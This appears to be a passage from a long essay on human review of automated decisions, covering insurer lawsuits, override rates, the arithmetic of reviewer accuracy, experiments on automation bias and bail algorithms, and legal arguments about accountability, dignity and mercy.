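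The best-known figure of this kind concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 refusals at a time in about ten seconds without opening the files, so the average does not mean that a doctor looked at each file for a second.

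Cigna disputed the report. It said the process only matched diagnosis codes with the tests and treatments it covered for them, and applied to bills for care patients had already received. If so, a doctor may have had little to read. But it would also mean that the software did most of the deciding, which is a problem if the insurer has promised that a doctor will do it.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. Under the plan's terms, a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken those terms by leaving that decision to an algorithm.

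A lawsuit against UnitedHealth involves a similar promise. Families of elderly patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the program guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but did not dismiss those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The families point to policy documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Neither the California nor the Minnesota ruling decided how carefully a doctor must read a file.

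The complaint against UnitedHealth also alleges that 90% of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed, and calls this the program's error rate. The figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nothing known about whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower, though many patients with good cases may have been too ill to try.

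Long review times are weaker evidence of judgment than short ones are of its absence, because a clerk may keep a file open for 20 minutes without reading it. The evidence of judgment is stronger if she spends longer on complicated files than on simple ones, and if the log records that she opened the documents that mattered.

### What override rates can prove

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, reported that advisers in Poland's job centres changed the program's category in only 0.58% of cases. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also describes corrections as rare but gives no rate. The Polish figure may miss some human influence, because an adviser who disagreed with a category could have adjusted how she recorded the person's answers instead.

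Even an exact override rate would not show whether advisers were paying attention, because it depends on both how often the system is wrong and how many of its mistakes they notice. For example, two offices could each handle 10,000 files and override the software in 58 of them, all correctly. In one, the software makes 60 mistakes and careful reviewers catch nearly all of them. In the other, it makes 1,200 and inattentive reviewers catch fewer than one in 20.

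| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the software | 60 | 1,200 |
| Overrides | 58 (0.58%) | 58 (0.58%) |
| Mistakes that take effect | 2 | 1,142 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | about 19 | about 1 |
| Mistakes in a sample of 200 accepted files | probably none | about 23 |

The last two rows show how an investigator could tell the offices apart. She could plant files with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority compares this to mystery shopping, and the EDPS recommends it where it would not harm anyone. Even 20 planted errors would separate these two offices, if the errors were about as hard to spot as real ones and reviewers could not recognise them as tests. The investigator could also have independent experts decide a random sample of the accepted files without seeing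 the software's answer. This would reveal the mistakes that reviewers had let through, which an audit of overrides alone would miss.

In Poland, the evidence about working conditions makes the pessimistic reading more likely. Advisers had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidance, and they were warned against correcting the system. They therefore had reasons to accept the program's answer even when they doubted it, although we can't tell from this evidence how many people it put in the wrong category.

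A high override rate is ambiguous too. The reviewers of airline passenger data who rejected at least five in six matches were clearly not rubber-stamping, but their rejections also showed how poor the matches were. The EDPS regards a system that needs frequent intervention as unfit for use until its developers have fixed it. Reviewers may also override good results out of distrust or prejudice, so investigators need to check whether the overrides were right.

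Courts are poorly placed to run such tests. Pasquale discusses the legal scholar Adam Samaha's idea of "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had really considered their cases. Samaha has doubts about the idea because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the courts that want better review often lack the power to impose audits. A judge usually sees one signed decision, years later, but an employer or a regulator can examine thousands while the reviewers are still at work. Courts can encourage such checks by holding missing evidence against the firm that failed to keep it, as the Amsterdam court did.

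## What human reviewers do to the quality of decisions

A reviewer with authority, training, evidence and time can still make decisions less accurate. She corrects some of the software's mistakes but also overturns some of its correct results. Which effect is larger depends on her skill and on how accurate the software is.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. The error rate after review is

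e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the share of decisions with errors she misses, and the second is the share with errors she introduces. Review reduces errors only if e·d exceeds (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions will fix 50 decisions and add 45 new errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. The bank then buys better software that makes only 20 mistakes per 1,000 applications. The same reviewer, working at the same rates, now fixes 10 decisions and adds 49 new errors, so the error rate rises from 2% to 5.9%.

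| Software's error rate (e) | Error rate after review (d = 50%, f = 5%) | Highest f at which review still helps (d = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 5.2% | 0.25% |

This reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the software errs in about 9% of cases, which is f/(d + f). She reduces errors overall if the software errs more often than that, but increases them if it errs less often, unless she becomes more reluctant to intervene. With very accurate software, even the best reviewer approves almost everything. By contrast, at least five in six of the airline passenger matches that the CJEU considered were wrong. Reviewing such matches reduces errors unless f is more than five times d.

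The model weights all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. California's SB 1120 requires a clinician to review an insurer's refusals but lets software approve treatment alone. If 2% of 1,000 refusals are wrong, the reviewer described above reverses 10 wrong refusals and 49 correct ones. This does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is at least five times as harmful as a wrong approval, as is surely the case for some treatments.

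It also treats d as a fixed number, when d depends on whether the reviewer and the software make the same mistakes. A loan officer who trusts the same misleading entry in a credit file as the software will miss the errors it causes, even if her judgment is otherwise good. Her accuracy when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how well she will check the software's decisions.

Finally, the model takes e as given. A developer who expects people to check the output may build more carefully, or may leave mistakes for the reviewers to catch. The developer can also learn from reviewers' corrections where the software fails, which lowers e later. Most experiments hold the software fixed, so they cannot detect these effects.

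### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, lowers d. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

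Explanations of AI recommendations have a poor record of preventing reviewers from being misled by them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, states that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

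Citations can also lead reviewers to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the model had the wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The samples are small, but the gap is large. It suggests that a benefits officer may be most likely to accept a wrong recommendation when it comes with a plausible reference to the regulations.

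Errors may also become harder to spot as they become rarer. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of faces that commercial software had confused. The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches made at a loose setting, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. They missed 21% of those made at a strict setting, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The few errors that remain at a strict setting involve people who look very alike.

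The volunteers also failed to confirm a third of the true matches, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. At those rates (d = 79%, f = 33%), review reduces total errors only if at least about 30% of the software's matches are false. In practice, f is probably lower, partly because most true matches are easier and partly because nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have made the volunteers suspicious. The volunteers also did not know what the software had concluded, whereas a police officer usually does and may therefore miss more false matches.

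In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Users approve one request after another until they stop reading them. The position paper proposes rotating supervisors, teaching them to recognise fatigue and making them practise the underlying work, but employers still need to test these remedies.

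### Whether people improve on the software

Experiments on people and AI often test whether the software helps the person. A law that requires human review depends on whether the person improves on the software, and the two results can differ for the same group of people.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main survey of past research, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision, as the laws in this field usually require.

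One set of experiments in the survey shows how much the effect of human involvement depends on the person's own skill. The experiments used the same design for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

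*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the survey, suggests that the losses may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. Participants learn whom to trust when they find out the correct answer after each case, but many experiments never tell them. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but reviewers at work often don't get that feedback either. A loan officer who confirms a wrong refusal, for example, will hardly ever learn that the applicant would have repaid.

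Later studies found the same pattern. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, the more accurate of two models was right 90% of the time, but people who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time. They must have overturned at least roughly 15% of its correct judgments. People did not significantly improve on the weaker model either.

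In medicine, the results have shifted as doctors and models have changed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Physicians with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

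*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors clearly benefited from using a customised version of GPT-4 in a trial of 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first reached 85% accuracy, and those who gave their own opinion first reached 82%, compared with 75% for those with the usual resources. But according to *AI Consilium*, the trial did not show that the doctors and the AI together were better than the AI alone.

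The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study give values of d and f for physicians. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers, as they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and spoiled 23 correct answers. The same counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. If the physicians' final answers are treated as a review of the model's, they corrected about a third of its errors (31 of 92) and spoiled about a tenth of its correct answers (67 of 644). Human review thus raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%. Review by physicians like these would reduce errors only if the model was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

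That model was Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the strongest available. GPT-5 was right about 93% of the time on a larger set of the same kind of questions, so the same reviewing habits would have done even more damage. However, an exam question contains everything needed to answer it, while a real patient may mention something that isn't in the file.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues predicted in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, or than AI that physicians control, at five basic cognitive tasks. They expect some clinical work to run without a physician by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of the comparisons they rely on, including one in which Google's AMIE system outperformed physicians in simulated examinations. These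 comparisons are stronger evidence about diagnosis than about care, because simulations don't test whether patients take their medicine.

### Judges who override bail scores

Researchers can use bail cases to study actual decisions with real consequences. In many American courts, software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial, and a judge may follow or override its recommendation.

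Bail decisions are hard to grade because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so the study could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for releasing more people.

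Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. This was partly because weaker judges overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more of the other low-risk defendants.

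An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of giving risk scores to a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. In a random half of them, the judge saw a score and a recommendation. This made the judge agree with the recommendation slightly more often but did not significantly change the error rate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Recommendations from Llama 3, a 2024 language model, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

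The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation with its strict cut-off, while Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before comparing. When the judge in Wisconsin saw no score, the software would have recommended cash bail in about 37% of cases, and the judge required it in 25%. The software may have ranked defendants well but used the wrong cut-off, in which case the county could change the cut-off instead of relying on a judge to correct it case by case.

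Whether the judge is preferable also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge even if an unnecessary demand for bail is only 35% as bad as a missed offence. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly preferable only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

Judges respond to incentives as well as information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows the software has an excuse if the defendant reoffends. Public pressure does not seem to make judges use the scores better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election followed advice to detain high-risk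 defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

Overrides can also affect groups differently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race, age and employment predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Black defendants received longer sentences, a disparity that an average error rate would not reveal.

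### Where reviewers add something

The best tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of facts the software did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar politics and experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court therefore could not identify the better judges by their override rates and would have to check how their decisions turned out.

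Reviewers can also notice when software malfunctions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff screening reports of child abuse were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account. But the same paper cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A reviewer with no independent evidence has little chance of telling whether a strange output reflects an unusual case or a malfunction.

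People reviewing face recognition results can use scars, marks and tattoos that the software may ignore. Edakoth and colleagues found that the share of errors reviewers missed varied almost twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy. A police force that plans to rely on human review should therefore test which product's mistakes its own officers are best at catching, and might reasonably choose a slightly less accurate product if they catch more of its mistakes.

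Disagreement is useful only if the two opinions are independent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and machines made different mistakes. The study combined separate opinions rather than asking one doctor to approve a finished answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's opinion was not independent when it saw the doctor's view first. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it saw them first, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

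An agency can keep an official's judgment independent through cognitive forcing, in which she decides before she sees the software's answer. It can then send the cases where the two answers differ to a second person. The official's answer should not automatically prevail. In Chanda and colleagues' study, there were 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the model's was right and the other wrong, and the model was right in 171 of them. This design saves no labour, because someone still has to decide every case from scratch, so it makes more sense for grave decisions, or for a sample, than for routine claims in bulk.

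### Reviewing every case or choosing which to review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, 20 of which restricted "solely" automated decisions. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a result, which includes having a human in the loop. He found two flaws in the policies. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies nonetheless make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Vendors and agencies can then blame frontline officials for errors those officials had little chance of catching.

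Later research qualifies the first finding somewhat. Some judges and physicians do correct algorithms well, and reviewers can remove most of a poor system's errors. But under a statute that only requires "a human", the reviewer will typically be average, and the average reviewer in these studies often makes a good system's decisions worse.

No trial seems to have directly compared review of every case with audits, sampling or appeals, so the choice between them rests on indirect evidence and arithmetic. If the reviewer from the first example checks 1,000 automated refusals, of which 20 are wrong, 59 decisions end up wrong. If she instead reviews only the 40 cases where applicants appeal, and 10 of those are among the 20 wrong refusals, a quarter of her files contain an error. She corrects five errors and reverses one or two correct refusals, which leaves 16 or 17 wrong decisions. She also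 has far more time for each file, which should improve both d and f.

Appeals work this well only if people use them. The appeal rate was about 0.2%, according to the complaint against UnitedHealth. At that rate, there would be two appeals in this example, and at least 18 errors would go uncorrected. Appeals also don't correct wrong approvals, because nobody appeals those.

Software can also choose the cases for review by flagging those it is least certain about. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. The experiment covered one model and one task and did not test reviewers. Flagging misses cases where the software is confident but wrong, so an agency also needs some random checks.

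A clerk who spends 2.4 minutes on each of the 1,000 files needs 40 hours. In the same time, she could read a random sample of 120 files for 20 minutes each. With a 2% error rate, she would expect to find two or three mistakes, so she would help few applicants directly. But if she discovers that half of the mistakes come from one misread field, fixing it brings the error rate down to 1% for everyone. A sample of this size can miss rare faults, since at an error rate of 1% there is about a 30% chance that it contains none.

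If accuracy is the only goal, it is hard to justify requiring people to review every case when the system is already more accurate than they are. Mandatory review is easier to justify when the system is often wrong, when one kind of error is much worse than the other, or when an appeal would come too late, such as after police arrest someone because of a false face match. For most bulk decisions, easy appeals and random audits seem a better use of the same staff. Dignity or accountability may still be reasons to have a person review every case.

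Green would make agencies settle such questions before they adopt an algorithm. Under his proposal for institutional oversight, an agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It must then publish the justification, and the public must review and approve it before the agency may use the algorithm. This would force agencies to measure d and f instead of assuming them. The proposal does less after adoption for a person with an unusual case, who still needs an appeal. The evidence would also go out of date whenever the vendor updates the software, because a reviewer who improved the old version's decisions may make the new version's decisions worse.

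## Whether the reasons for preferring humans survive better machines

When a human reviewer makes a good system's decisions less accurate, accuracy is not a reason to keep the reviewer. Anyone who still wants human review needs another reason that would hold even if machines improved.

Suppose a housing agency stops a woman's rent subsidy because she returned a form three weeks late. Its officials get one in 20 of these decisions wrong, and its software one in 100. The software also treats like cases alike and explains its results more clearly. If she would still prefer an official to decide, she must want something other than a correct, consistent and well-explained result.

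### Accuracy

In this example the software is more accurate. Even some defenders of human judgment expect that to become normal. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, predict that the argument that people can catch machines' errors "will wear thin as technology evolves".

Huq treats accuracy as a property of the whole system. Criminal courts accept that proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions. Similarly, he thinks the main question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. If the system's data are poor, the agency should fix them for everyone. A right to see a person after a refusal has a drawback, because people whose refusals were correct will appeal too. Huq calls them the "Elizabeth Taylors", and expects wealth, knowledge or social class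 to be a better predictor than merit of who appeals.

Huq's example of discretion making things worse is federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court stopped treating the sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm, as binding on judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Judges may have been responding to facts the guidelines ignored, so the wider differences do not prove that they made more errors. Huq doubts that explanation, and the racial disparities give him some reason to.

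Huq's case against individual review has a gap, because someone has to discover that the data are poor, and a complaint like Taylor's is one way to do that. Huq accepts that individual cases may help diagnose such faults, alongside audits.

Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people have a harmful bias towards humans even when machines perform better. Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but announced no policy change in response to the 1,010 deaths in crashes with human drivers in 2018. Those totals are hard to compare, because human drivers covered far more miles. Woods also reports one crash per 3.34 million miles for Teslas with their semi-autonomous features on, against one per 492,000 miles for American drivers generally. These figures are weak evidence for removing the driver, because people tend to use such features on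 motorways, where crashes are rarer, and a human driver was supposed to be supervising the car.

In some of the medical studies Woods discusses, patients preferred a human provider even when researchers had told them that the human was less effective. They may have been mistaken, or they may have been giving up some accuracy for something else they valued. Woods allows that some patients gain from a doctor's warmth and respect, but adds that implicit bias can make doctors worse than algorithms at diagnosing disease in underserved groups. A patient may reasonably choose to give up some accuracy in her own care, but it is much harder to justify a law that makes that choice for everyone.

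In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) proposes a right to demand AI and a duty to use it where it outperforms people. She would also prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. Regulators would compare people and machines on performance, access, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability rules. She cites aviation as a precedent, where planes may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

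The aviation precedent is narrower than the proposal because the pilots stay on board and everyone agrees on what counts as a safe distance between two planes. There is no such agreement on what makes a criminal sentence good or a reason for losing a home fair. One of Lobel's own examples, a study in which algorithmic tools improved the work of child welfare staff, supports giving officials software but not excluding them.

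Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots*, applies the same outlook to judges and would evaluate the result while ignoring the process. In his test, a program and, say, ten average humans do the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing whose it is. The program is good enough if it does at least as well as the average human. An AI judge would have to write opinions that the panel finds persuasive. Courts would first use AI to draft opinions for judges, then let it decide cases if judges consistently adopted its drafts. Volokh expects this to require constitutional amendments, and his main practical worry is that people would hack the programs or exploit glitches in them.

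Blind grading is a fair way to compare opinions, but judges' adoption of drafts is poor evidence that the drafts are right. Physicians in the experiments on AI advice often accepted wrong answers that came with plausible sources, and judges may do the same with a fluent draft. Before giving the software a larger role, a court would need judges to decide a sample of cases without seeing the drafts. Persuasiveness is also a flawed measure, since a panel can find a mistaken opinion convincing.

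### Reasons and the person who gives them

Correcting errors is only one job for a human in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also describe people who justify decisions, protect dignity, bear responsibility, slow a process down or keep it going in an emergency. Each job has different requirements. An emergency operator needs practice and a working switch, while an official who is there to show respect needs time with the applicant. If a legislature requires "a human" without naming the job, the person may do none of them. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) cites the three scholars for the point that people sometimes serve only as "warm bodies".

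Part of a judge's job is to justify decisions, so good results alone may not be enough. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that the debate has concentrated on whether an AI judge's decisions would conform to the law and has neglected whether the process provides explanation, accountability and reciprocity. He treats the loss of these qualities as a potential drawback of replacing human judges, but does not rule out AI judges in every context. *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024) argues that his analysis supports an intuition many judges share, that judging means reasoning towards a conclusion rather than back from one.

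Software that chooses a result and then composes an argument for it would not fit that description. Neither would a judge who does the same, though readers of the judgment could not easily tell. Human officials often give no reasons at all. Huq's examples include police stopping people on the street and the US Supreme Court declining to hear a case. He adds that an automated system does contain reasons, because people chose its goals, data and input features before they knew whom it would affect.

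The woman with the late form could learn from reasons of that kind why lateness generally ends a subsidy, but not whether it matters that she was in hospital, unless the designers had anticipated hospital stays. A more capable system could read her letter and reply to it, so on this point the objection to machines weakens as they improve.

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, holds that legitimate reasons must be "expressed in language by a responsible person". Part of his argument contrasts language, which is flexible and open, with computer code, which is meant to remove ambiguity. That contrast is less useful now that language models run on code but produce ordinary language, though they still do not meet his requirement that a responsible person give the reasons.

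### Accountability

Pasquale responds to the ideal of a rule of law and not of men by arguing that automation cannot remove people from decisions. It moves responsibility from judges and officials to whoever writes the software. He therefore wants the law to attribute each automated judgment to particular people and make them explain it. He still accepts some automation, such as a chatbot that issues fishing licences, and concedes that the worse people do a job now, the better a robot looks by comparison.

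People will still need someone accountable for mistakes when machines improve. Software that is wrong in only one case in 100 still wrongly stops some subsidies, and the people who lose them need someone who can explain the mistake, pay them back and face consequences. But that person doesn't have to be the one who decided the case. The head of the agency chose the software and can withdraw it, so she has more control over its errors than a clerk who confirms 200 results a day.

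Putting the clerk there may make accountability worse. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, from SSRC's Just Tech, uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for how workers end up absorbing responsibility for a system's failures. A car's crumple zone protects its passengers by collapsing in a crash, and the clerk would similarly protect the agency's management. An accountability rule should therefore hold responsible the people who could have prevented the error.

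### Dignity

Lawyers use "dignity" loosely. Huq cites a survey that found five meanings in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices alone. Two of the possible meanings lead to different conclusions about whether to prefer humans when machines improve.

One reason for preferring humans concerns how the process treats people, but Huq thinks a machine may already do better on this count. An official in a busy welfare office may rank a claimant within minutes, dislike her, and discuss her failings in front of others, while software does not despise anyone. Huq notes that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that claimants might also find software less humiliating. He acknowledges that this is a guess about welfare offices, but it can be tested. An unhurried, courteous official might treat claimants better than either the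 busy official or the software, if the agency would pay for her.

The other meaning of dignity concerns who may judge a person at all. On this view, only someone who can recognise the claimant as a fellow human should decide her fate, and a machine would not qualify however courteous or accurate it became. The hurried official has that capacity but doesn't use it if she signs the file unread, and it is hard to see what the claimant has gained. This version of dignity supports a human decision only if the human attends to the case, which takes a lot of staff time when there are many cases.

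Huq discusses a 2006 case in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state, in certain circumstances, to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court reasoned that this would treat people as objects. Human officials would have given the order, so having a human decide does not guarantee dignity, and a rule about who decides cannot replace limits on what the state may do.

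People also object that software judges them as members of a group. Huq finds this only partly convincing. Suppose the agency accuses the woman of lying because most people with her profile lie. She would face the accusation whether or not she had told the truth, so punishing her would give nobody a reason to be honest. Evidence about her own conduct avoids this problem. But machines can use such evidence and officials can rely on stereotypes, so the objection is to group-based evidence, whether a person or a machine uses it. The objection also matters less for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, than for findings of fault.

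Some research suggests that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Lat calls this difference the "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. Huq suspects that the wish for human contact is partly habit, and that the next generation may find automated decisions mundane. Coglianese also expects the preference to fade. If they are right, the preference is still a good reason to let people choose a human today, but a poor reason to deny software to those who prefer it.

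Tamez and Symons distinguish a person's intrinsic dignity, which nobody can lose, from the dignity of judicial office, which can diminish. A court that issued automated judgments might lose some of the standing that makes losing parties accept its orders, even if it wronged no litigant.

### Mercy and discretion

If the woman was late for no good reason, justice may require the agency to stop the subsidy, and she can then only ask for mercy. In a February 2026 lecture, described in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez argued that mercy is by definition undeserved and that legal rules cannot fully explain it. He therefore expects mercy to be far harder to automate than justice. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez go further in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) and call automating mercy impossible, even in principle.

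The claim that mercy needs a human is partly true by definition. If an agency programmed its software to forgive a first late form, everyone who met the condition would be entitled to forgiveness, so it would no longer be mercy. Forgiving one claimant in 50 at random would be a lottery. Still, a claimant who files late mainly wants her rent paid, and a generous rule would help her more reliably than an official's sympathy. The claim is more persuasive where no rule could list the grounds in advance, as when a judge spares a defendant after hearing his whole story.

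Huq replies that mercy cannot support a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy. But a country may sensibly give every prisoner the right to petition someone who can grant a pardon, even though no prisoner has a right to receive one. That person can act after software has decided, as Huq recognises in some cases, so a human need not decide every case from the start. However, as the sentencing example illustrates, officials may be more merciful to people who resemble them.

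Huq also doubts that a human reviewer's discretion adds much when a case raises facts that nobody foresaw. Many statutes fix a closed list of relevant facts, so a new fact does not affect the decision. Even an open standard, such as whether a defendant is dangerous, may settle into predictable sub-rules after hundreds of cases. In 2020 he did set limits on automation, because he thought the tools were unsuited to questions of causation and to decisions with a moral element. Those limits were technical, and he thought the one on causation might disappear within a decade. If machines come to handle moral questions well, his argument gives no separate reason to exclude them.

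### Democratic control and trading places

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson offer a reason meant to hold however much machines improve. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be open to the effects of such decisions, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant, which makes the verdict an act of self-rule among equals. A machine does not face that possibility. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, their article concludes that some kinds of robotic judging are too troubling to allow.

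The argument best fits juries, its main example. It is weaker for salaried officials. A housing officer could in theory lose her job and need a subsidy, but the prospect may be too remote to influence her, and a wealthy judge is unlikely ever to face eviction. One could reply that a human decision-maker is valuable because she has the same legal standing as the person she judges, however unlikely they are to change places. The argument then applies to more decision-makers, but gives less assurance that they will feel for the person in front of them.

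Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if human judges avoid cruelty because they are subject to the law themselves, strict limits on penalties might keep a machine from being cruel. This reply works if being judged by an equal is valuable for its effects, but if it is valuable in itself, no design feature can replace it and better performance is irrelevant.

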